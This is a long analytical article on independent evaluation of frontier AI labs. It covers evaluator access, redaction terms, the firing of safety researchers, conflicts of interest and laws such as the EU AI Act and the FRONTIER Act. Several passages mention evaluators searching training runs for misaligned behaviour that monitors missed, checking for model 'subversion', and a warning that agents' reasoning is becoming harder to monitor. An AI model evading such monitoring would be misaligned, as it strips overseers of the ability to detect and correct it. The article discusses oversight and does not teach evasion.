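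The two organisations plan to follow this with a longer assessment in early 2027. According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, it would last about eight weeks and cover more models. Transluce would also learn how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release models. That would be important because good tests do little to prevent harm if the people who decide on releases ignore them.

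**METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, read recorded runs from training and testing, and study monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within the training run, subject to whatever access and safety arrangements the two sides agree. It can search the data and design experiments to test any suspicions it forms.

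This freedom covers only one training run. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment at a developer, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example. METR could still learn a great deal from one very large run, since training on that scale gives a model many chances to misbehave. But it could not assume that other runs, with different tasks and rewards, were equally good or bad.

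OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, this time of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI intends it to be broader than their summer trial, but they had not settled its scope when OpenAI announced the pilots.

**Goodfire** is the least like an independent inspector. Its researchers will use the company's interpretability software to monitor training runs, diagnose unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. OpenAI described its own researchers as the primary audience, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

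Goodfire's work may improve safety more directly than a critical report would, because OpenAI's engineers can use its findings during training. But the work is harder to count as outside scrutiny, because Goodfire is helping to fix the models and would partly be judging its own work if it later judged them safe.

### Can evaluators talk freely to employees?

Documents usually leave out some of what staff know. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. In October, METR proposed private interviews with developers' staff, and it interviewed Anthropic employees for its assessment of AI-assisted research.

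At OpenAI, Apollo can talk only to employees the company has approved, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, which helps when Apollo already knows whom to ask for but does little for an employee who wants to raise a concern without the company finding out.

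Apollo also needs a formal confirmation from OpenAI, which OpenAI calls an attestation, before it can publish something based on a conversation with an employee, unless it establishes the fact independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had failed for a week, Apollo could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it or if Apollo found the gap in the monitoring records. Otherwise, Apollo would have to leave the failure out, though it could still say that OpenAI had declined an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions.

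This rule is reasonable in some respects. Employees can be wrong or may know only part of the story, and a report that repeated their unconfirmed remarks would deserve little trust. A formal confirmation also gives readers a statement for which OpenAI is accountable.

But the rule is least useful when a conversation is the only evidence. If a manager dismissed a warning in a meeting, there may be no record for Apollo to find, and OpenAI would have an obvious reason not to confirm the story. Asking for confirmation could also expose the source, since OpenAI chose the people Apollo can speak to and might easily guess who talked.

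Internal messages could sometimes settle such a question, but Von Arx complained that none of the four evaluators had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Without it, Apollo has fewer ways to confirm what an employee says, so it depends more on OpenAI's attestations.

OpenAI's recent firing of three safety researchers who were closely involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack may make employees more cautious still. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had in some way shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He did not claim to know whether the firings were justified, but worried that they would discourage others from talking to evaluators. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds, because employees who are unsure exactly what they may share will tend to share less than they are allowed to.

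### Publication and "meta-transparency"

All four of OpenAI's evaluators can publish findings after the company redacts confidential information, and Anthropic can require redactions from METR. The agreements differ in what the companies can remove and how an evaluator can respond:

| Agreement | What the evaluator may publish | Grounds for redaction | Ways to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with no veto | Narrowly defined | Question a redaction publicly without revealing what it hides |
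| Apollo at OpenAI | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Explain how redactions affect the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A report on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Appeal to executives and a board committee; disclose any meaningful effect on conclusions |

Transluce's category of "non-public information" is very broad, since evaluators are embedded to learn what isn't public and nearly everything they learn falls under it. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, so OpenAI cannot dictate its opinions, but OpenAI could ask it to remove much of the evidence for them. The appeals process offers some protection, although the final appeal goes to a committee within OpenAI's structure.

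Apollo's terms are better on this point, since OpenAI has promised not to redact a finding simply for being unfavourable. The promise may be difficult to enforce, because the most embarrassing evidence about a training run will often contain technical details that OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep secret. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI redacted a finding to protect those details or to avoid embarrassment.

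Apollo therefore puts a lot of weight on what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Its reports will cover the questions it could not assess as well as its conclusions. Without this right, if Apollo reported finding no evidence of subversion, readers could not tell whether it had searched the relevant records or OpenAI had withheld them.

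This is a clear improvement on METR's pilot with four companies earlier in 2026, which allowed any company to withdraw without public disclosure. Transluce has secured similar terms and will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum.

In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR could disclose how heavily it relied on redacted evidence, so readers knew to treat its estimates with caution, though they still could not check them. Meta-transparency shows readers how much a public report leaves out and may embarrass a company into withholding less, but it cannot supply the missing evidence.

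### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Altman promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. OpenAI's critics say the same of the whole programme. Mowshowitz pointed to the short pilots, the lack of Slack access and the restricted contact with staff. He was pleased that the work was happening at all and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but he saw the agreements as a retreat from the original commitment.

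The three fired researchers agreed. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already made the promise in public. Another, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Both men had reason to be unhappy with OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point.

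Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each evaluator and kept the final say over much of what they could investigate. Some variation makes sense because Goodfire and Transluce need different data. The larger problem is that four narrow studies can leave important questions unexamined. Mowshowitz noted that none of the pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Yet in September OpenAI had wanted assessors to check whether its teams followed the conditions in their safety cases.

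OpenAI disputes that the access is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said they would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Gaby Raila, a company spokesperson, said there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Raila has a point, because companies and evaluators are still working out how to do this. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard gives them a common way to describe an evaluator's working conditions, but does not settle how much an embedded team should see. There are also scientific reasons to begin with narrow questions. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluating a system of several agents instead of a single model adds many sources of variation to the result (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*,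 2026).

Those are good reasons for OpenAI to start small, but they do not explain why Altman promised more or justify every limit. Reading Slack messages, for example, would not make an experiment harder to interpret. The planned follow-up with Transluce and the unfinished agreement with METR on monitoring will be early tests of whether OpenAI means to expand access.

With METR, Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. It says METR's access is comparable to that of its own risk teams, and it cannot veto METR's findings. But SecureBio needs approval to publish, which falls well short of Amodei's standard of publication "without editorial control".

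Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have promised less. In September they joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing a White House accord in which they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. A company could arguably keep that promise by hiring an outside firm to review its safety practices, without giving anyone access to its offices or internal systems.

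## What can stop an evaluator from speaking?

Evaluators who find something alarming inside a company may have signed a contract that stops them from publishing it. Even if the contract lets them publish, they may hold back because they want the company to invite them again, depend on its money, or fear a lawsuit. They may also never hear about a problem if employees are afraid to talk to them. There is good evidence that some of these pressures have affected real evaluations, but little evidence for others.

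### Contracts

The effect of a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) depends on how it defines confidential information. A narrow definition might cover only a model's architecture and training methods, while a broad one can cover everything the evaluator learns on the job, including its findings. Some contracts also have a consent clause. One seen by Reuters could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. If a model's release is a week away, a slow reply from the company can have the same effect as a refusal.

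In 2024 METR said that all its early work on GPT-4 and Claude had been under nondisclosure agreements. It had not had "any right or responsibility to disclose our findings to anyone outside the labs", and there was no formal expectation that its results would affect the companies' decisions to deploy the models. METR asked people not to call this work an audit. It later said it had wanted to dispel the idea that it officially oversaw the companies and that it would tell the public about anything really concerning.

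METR published some of this work despite the NDAs, in a March 2023 report on both models. But nobody outside the companies could have taken METR's silence as a good sign.

Days after Amodei promised publication "without editorial control", OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have changed its position in talks with some evaluators.

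Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately characterise *all* of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Neither reply rules out what the anonymous sources described, because some of Anthropic's discussions could still have matched their description, and OpenAI could still have been seeking approval rights over parts of reports. The agreement that Anthropic announced with METR a week later contained no veto, so if Anthropic had asked METR for one, it dropped the request.

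Companies and evaluators can also disagree in good faith. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information that companies most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

A company can also influence a report without removing any facts. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face break-in in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that nothing important to their conclusions was removed apart from the redactions. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text. Letting a company comment is a good way to catch mistakes, but emphasis and tone affect what journalists and politicians take from a report, and readers cannot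 compare the published version with the draft.

AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026), which had more than 100 signatories, proposed limits on these contracts. It called for narrower NDAs and for redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. It also called for a time limit on the redaction process, so that a company couldn't delay a report indefinitely by arguing over redactions. Evaluators would be able to speak promptly to the company's board without going through management, which could be particularly useful when a finding is urgent but too sensitive to publish.

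### Selection and future access

A developer that chooses its own evaluators can influence the results without putting pressure on any of them. Suppose three in ten competent evaluators would find a body of evidence alarming. A developer that picked one at random would have a 30% chance of hearing an objection, but if it knew the evaluators' past work, it could pick one of the other seven, who might honestly give a favorable opinion.

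Using several evaluators reduces this problem if they all examine the same question. If a company picked four at random from a large group like this one, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one would object. The signatories of the open letter therefore wanted companies to embed several organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differed. OpenAI's four pilots offer less protection than four evaluators examining the same question would, because their assignments are largely different.

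Developers can also influence evaluators because they control future access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI and the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so. A developer doesn't need to threaten anyone if it can decline to renew a contract without giving a reason.

Direct evidence shows that METR has taken future access into account. METR disclosed that it left some unflattering claims out of its report on four companies, partly to protect its working relationships. METR and Redwood's investigators also admitted that fear of deterring future invitations influenced how they wrote about Hugging Face. Since these examples are known only from the evaluators' own disclosures, the problem may be at least as common among evaluators who are less open about it.

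There is less evidence that developers punish criticism. Apollo Research advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and Anthropic let Apollo test Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May 2026 and received much deeper access in October. These examples suggest that an evaluator can deliver unwelcome findings and keep its access, but they cannot show how a developer would treat an evaluator whose report forced it to cancel a profitable release.

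An evaluator that can work with several developers also has some protection, because no single developer can shut it out of the field. Reuters reported that companies and evaluators were discussing a rule barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The rule would reduce the risk of leaks between rivals, but it would also make evaluators more dependent on one host. METR has since announced work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so no such ban seems to apply to whole organisations, though one could still apply to individual staff.

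### Money

Donors support METR, so it can afford to refuse payment from the companies it evaluates and avoid the most obvious conflict of interest. According to CNBC (2026), METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures are not strictly comparable because donors may pay a commitment over several years. But with that much money, METR could lose a developer's goodwill and still pay its full-time staff, who numbered fewer than 50.

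Donors can have interests of their own. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, is among the critics who doubt that METR is independent, given its links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. METR's stated policy is to turn down money from the companies' executives as well. But the rule as stated does not cover investors or ordinary employees, so it only partly answers the complaint.

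*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) made a broader version of this criticism. It argued that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people consider AI a threat to humanity's survival. It also pointed to people who move between AI companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for the funder Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, a member of the forum.

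*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) also reported attacks on evaluators for their ties to effective altruism. The two complaints point to different biases, since a donor who owns shares in an AI company might prefer reassuring findings, while a donor who believes AI could kill everyone might prefer alarming ones. There's no reason to expect these biases to cancel out. Links between people do not by themselves show that anyone changed a result, but they are a good reason for evaluators to disclose their funders.

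Government funding solves some of these problems. The AI Security Institute does not need a developer's fees, and no private donor can withdraw its budget. But ministers set that budget, and a government that wants its AI industry to grow may not welcome bad news about it. Public funding also doesn't give an evaluator access to a company's models.

Paid contracts can support a much larger industry, but they put its independence at greater risk. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who writes an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of the policy nonprofit Fathom, worried that evaluators who depend on large AI companies for revenue would "start rubber-stamping stuff". Both described an incentive, without giving an example of a paid evaluator that had suppressed a finding.

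Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture combines several of these conflicts. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would evaluate and attack its models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic pays for the work directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. If spread evenly, that is at least $200 million a year per company, nearly three times METR's $71 million in commitments.

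Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, Tom's Guide reported. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI. An unfavourable report from Faculty could therefore damage Accenture's relationship with Anthropic and make a technology it helps customers adopt look less safe. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict at Enron, which it audited while also selling it consulting services.

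The open letter appeared on the same day as Anthropic's announcement. Its signatories wanted embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, and Accenture seems to fall short of this condition because of the joint business group. They objected to payment or rewards only if these depended on the findings, so Anthropic's direct funding could meet that condition.

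Anthropic has a reasonable defence for starting this way. It said the work was too urgent to wait for a settled funding system, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture can also hire and train people on a scale that a small nonprofit would struggle to match. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". He is right, and this gives Accenture a reason to protect its reputation, but the same incentive did not prevent Arthur Andersen's audit failures at Enron.

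Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposed one form of pooled funding in July 2025. Frontier developers would pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, would help set up. With a pool, no single company could cut off an evaluator's income. The protection would be much weaker if the developers also decided who received the money, since they could agree to stop funding a critic.

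### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have tried to set common rules on independence. Transluce's *Governance* gives 4 December 2025 as the publication date of AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce chairs. The open letter gives AEF-1 as an example of the conditions its signatories want to standardise and enforce, and names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters.

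A second critique, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps. According to Bak-Coleman, its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Donors can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He gives the invented example of an evaluator who decides to write a favourable report after the company he is evaluating offers him a job at four times his salary.

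The gap on job offers matters because developers and evaluators recruit from the same small group of specialists, and developers can usually pay more. An evaluator could close the gap fairly easily by asking staff to report any offer and taking anyone who receives one off the assignment. Banning everyone who has ever worked for a developer would be much more damaging, because it would have excluded many of the people who know how these companies operate, including Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before she founded METR.

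Bak-Coleman also argued that AEF-1 cannot stop developers from using future access as leverage. He is probably right, since a standard that evaluators adopt among themselves does not oblige a developer to invite anyone back. The letter has the same weakness. Its signatories, who had grown to more than 200 by October, include staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, though they all signed in a personal capacity. Some work for organisations that would benefit if developers had to avoid competitors like Accenture. The conditions may still be right, but that interest is a reason to want someone other than evaluators to settle the final rules.

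### Employees who talk to evaluators

A developer can also try to keep an evaluator from learning something by putting pressure on its own staff. In early October 2026, concern about this centred on OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, which The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October. According to Common Dreams, people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had accused the researchers of giving confidential information to "a third-party AI safety organization". OpenAI did not name the organisation or say what the information was.

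The researchers gave their own accounts on 8 October, and these differed from one another:

- Korbak, the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, said OpenAI told him, with nothing in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he believed the real reason was that he had warned that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.
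- Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing intellectual property. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).
- Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

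OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. On 9 October it said an investigation had found that all three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) published the full statement. OpenAI also told NPR that the researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment.

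It is unclear what information the researchers shared, with whom, or whether they had permission. It is also unclear whether OpenAI fired them for helping METR or for raising safety concerns. Both sides agree that the stated issue was the handling of sensitive information, but Wang's account of the email makes it unlikely that contact with evaluators explains all three cases. Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers". The public evidence is not strong enough to confirm that or to clear OpenAI.

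Balesni says the dismissals left former colleagues afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is second-hand testimony from someone in a dispute with the company, but the fear would be understandable. If Korbak's account is accurate, an employee whose job was to talk to evaluators could be fired for how he did it, without a written explanation of what he had done wrong. OpenAI had also fired two other researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was also unclear what they had supposedly leaked.

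OpenAI has good reasons to punish leaks. An evaluator's visit does not entitle employees to share whatever they like, and a company that could not enforce its rules would probably let fewer outsiders in. But OpenAI could enforce its rules with less damage by telling staff in advance exactly what they may share, and by giving written reasons when it thinks someone has broken the rules. An outside investigator could also examine the evidence confidentially and report whether it supported the dismissals.

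The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not pull back completely. It signed a new agreement with METR in November, though a narrower one than METR had proposed. Evaluators can rely less on what employees tell them by examining records and transcripts directly. The open letter's signatories asked for access to both such material and relevant staff, including candid one-on-one conversations.

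### The threat of a lawsuit

If an evaluator publishes confidential information without permission, the developer may sue for breach of contract or for revealing trade secrets. It could seek damages or ask a court to block further disclosure. Even a weak case could hurt a nonprofit with a few dozen staff, which would have to pay lawyers and spend months defending itself against a company that has raised tens of billions of dollars. Whistleblower laws may protect some disclosures, depending on who makes them and to whom.

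Researchers who have never signed an NDA can face legal risks too. AI developers forbid certain uses of their products to prevent abuse, but a researcher who tests whether a chatbot will help with a crime may break these rules. In March 2024, more than 200 researchers signed an open letter about such rules. They warned that evaluators feared losing their accounts or facing legal action, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*.

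The signatories wanted a safe harbour, a promise that companies would not punish people for responsible research. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* divides this into legal and technical protection. Researchers need both, because a company that promises not to sue could still end a study by closing the researcher's account.

A safe harbour of this kind would do little for an embedded evaluator, whose legal problem comes from a contract it chose to sign. Such an evaluator would need an exception in the contract itself, such as permission to report an urgent danger to a regulator. In their letter of September 2026, the evaluators called for "reasonable protections against retaliatory litigation" and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The funding could matter as much as the legal protection, because an evaluator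 that runs out of money may have to give up a case it would otherwise win.

The evidence for this pressure is mostly researchers' stated fears, which is weaker than the evidence on contracts, where METR has described the terms it worked under. Suing a nonprofit for warning the public about a dangerous model could also look bad for a developer, and might draw more attention to the warning. But an evaluator deciding whether to publish cannot count on these risks to deter the developer.

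### Do evaluators make companies look safer than they are?

Some critics think evaluators do harm even when they speak freely. An AI company can mention its outside evaluators when asked whether its models are safe, even though the evaluators can't stop a release. The public may then assume that somebody is in charge, and politicians may feel less need to pass a law. Critics who believe AI could cause human extinction add that evaluations misplace the burden of proof, because developers carry on unless an outsider finds a danger, when they ought to prove their work is safe before continuing.

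Recent events support part of this argument. The White House accord of September 2026 included outside evaluation among a few voluntary measures, while the Trump administration was declining to regulate. CNBC observed that evaluators had taken on outsized importance because there was no federal push for regulation. Mother Jones also objected that OpenAI and its evaluators described their assessments as "collaborations", a word that can make the relationship sound closer than an inspection should be.

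METR replied in 2024 that it had never claimed to provide meaningful oversight. It said its priority was to develop methods that governments, companies or other evaluators could use, which did not require it to be an auditor. It wanted formal arrangements and commitments on access, which it did not yet have. It also said companies' unwillingness to share access and information held back outside evaluation more than METR's own limited capacity did. The signatories of the 2026 letter took a similar position, describing embedded evaluation as a complement to wider outside oversight, not a replacement for it.

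Evaluators cannot restrain a developer that decides to ignore them, as critics say. The critics' claim that evaluators make regulation less likely is harder to establish, because evaluations also give lawmakers evidence and workable tests. A law requiring companies to test for dangerous capabilities would be difficult to enforce if nobody knew how to run the tests. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack hardly made OpenAI look safe, since it gave the public details of a serious failure, and METR's president took the subject to the Senate a month later.

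The objection has more force when a company publicises an evaluator's involvement but prevents the evaluator from explaining how little it could check. OpenAI did not do this with GPT-4, since its system card acknowledged that METR's predecessor could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version. People still came to think of METR as an auditor, and METR had to correct them itself, which it could not have done if a contract had forbidden it to discuss its access.

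## Does any law require outside evaluation?

No law in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom simply requires developers to let outsiders test a model before release. The European rules come closest. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but an audit is different from a test. Suppose a company's safety plan says it will check every new model for help with biological weapons. A compliance auditor would confirm that the company ran the check and recorded the result. An evaluator would run its own tests and might find an ability that the company's check had missed. Companies can also voluntarily promise outside audits or tests, but they usually face no penalty for breaking the promise.

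| Rule or proposal | Status | Outside assessment | Does it reach the model's capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | External evaluators, with exceptions, for companies that sign the Code | Yes |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Disclosure of any outside evaluation | No duty to test |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Disclosure of any outside evaluation | No duty to test |
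| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | Annual audit | No, only compliance |
| US executive order | Signed 2 June 2026, voluntary | Government testing | Yes |
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary | Assessment of a company's controls | Only indirectly |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In House committees, with a rewrite under way on 1 December 2026 | Annual audit, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Verifiers judge whether the developer controls the risk |
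| American AI Security Act | Introduced 10 November 2026, in House committees | Government review before release | Yes |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The Act requires developers to evaluate these models and try to make them misbehave, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators.

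The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a voluntary document that describes one way to comply with the EU AI Act, calls for outside evaluation. According to METR's comparison of frontier AI laws, updated on 28 July 2026, signatories should engage independent external evaluators for each new frontier model, and again at least every six months for their most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta has not, so it has to show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

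A signatory does not need an external evaluator for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. This exception spares evaluators from repeating their work after every minor update. But the developer makes the comparison, so if it underestimates a new model's abilities, it may skip the outside test that would have corrected the mistake. The Code also excuses a signatory that searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, which could matter because so few specialists are available. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

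The Code calls for whatever level of access is adequate to assess the risk, rather than a fixed level. Its examples include access to the chain of thought, the model's activations and a version with minimal safeguards. Evaluators should also get enough computing power and relevant information, such as the system prompt and earlier test results. The Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days. But the developer only has to provide deep access as far as it can do so while keeping the model secure. An evaluator who received only the public version for a week could reasonably call that inadequate, but no rule guarantees access to the activations.

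Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself. Article 92 of the AI Act allows this if a company's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also request access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

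This power could, for the first time, give outside evaluators access that does not depend on the developer's goodwill. But the Commission does not have to use it, so a developer could release many models without ever being evaluated under it.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 places most of its duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks and work with third parties. With each new model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, but they can comply by reporting that they used none.

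However, the law makes the framework binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a company includes outside testing in its framework, that voluntary promise becomes enforceable. This may also lead companies to promise less, and a company that regrets a commitment can revise its framework if it publishes its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act will require more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports than SB 53. METR describes the two laws as otherwise quite similar, and the RAISE Act does not add a requirement to hire evaluators or auditors.

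From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require each large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor must understand the safety of frontier models and have no financial interest in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on what it finds. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary, but can require the auditor to read them on site and sign a confidentiality agreement. The developer then has 30 days to post a summary of the findings and a redacted version of the report on its website.

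METR calls this a procedural audit because the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether a model is safe. The auditor checks that the developer wrote and followed its framework, made the risk assessments it had promised, and published the required reports. This would catch a company that skipped its own tests, but a company could still pass if its tests were too weak to detect a dangerous ability.

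Two California bills from 2025 dealt with outside assessors. An early version of SB 813 would let the state authorise private organisations to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Certification would be voluntary and would cover both a developer's precautions against harm and its paperwork. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct, but would not require any developer to hire one. METR's July 2026 comparison includes neither bill among the laws that govern frontier developers.

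### Voluntary testing and the White House Accord

The US government's own testing is voluntary. Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, agencies are to develop a framework that lets developers give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order explicitly rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. All three already had testing agreements with CAISI, so it required little new from them.

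The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, deals mainly with companies' own controls. The companies promised four layers of oversight:

- Controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
- An internal team to check that these controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator to check the same thing.
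- An independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The external assessor is to determine whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to the text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An assessor might do this by attacking a model's safeguards or, less thoroughly, by reading the company's monitoring procedures and interviewing the staff responsible. Either approach could satisfy the accord, which sets no testing method and creates no common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out.

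The signatories also acknowledged that it might make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. Until then, a company that ignores the accord risks embarrassment but not a fine.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require both a compliance audit and a judgement about whether the developer's precautions are good enough. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place heavier duties on bigger companies.

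A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its own framework, on terms very similar to those in Illinois. The framework would also have to explain how the developer uses a third party to assess whether its models might cross its risk thresholds. Since the developer would have to comply with the framework, this comes close to requiring some outside evaluation of capabilities, though the developer could largely choose what kind.

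A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these verifiers and could revoke their licences. The verifier would assess whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including for models that only the company's staff used. It would report at least every six months.

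Several terms address problems that evaluators have met in their voluntary agreements:

- The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold it back or edit it first.
- The report would have to describe any material limits on the verifier's access.
- If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to report this.
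- If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use.

Verifiers would also be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe they had failed to prevent, which would make the work less risky for a small organisation. A developer could still sue a verifier for revealing its secrets.

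The hardest part of the verifier's job would be deciding whether a developer's precautions are adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of both. Capability tests can help estimate the risk, but they cannot determine how many new medicines would justify a small chance of a pandemic. Two competent verifiers could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the precautions are adequate.

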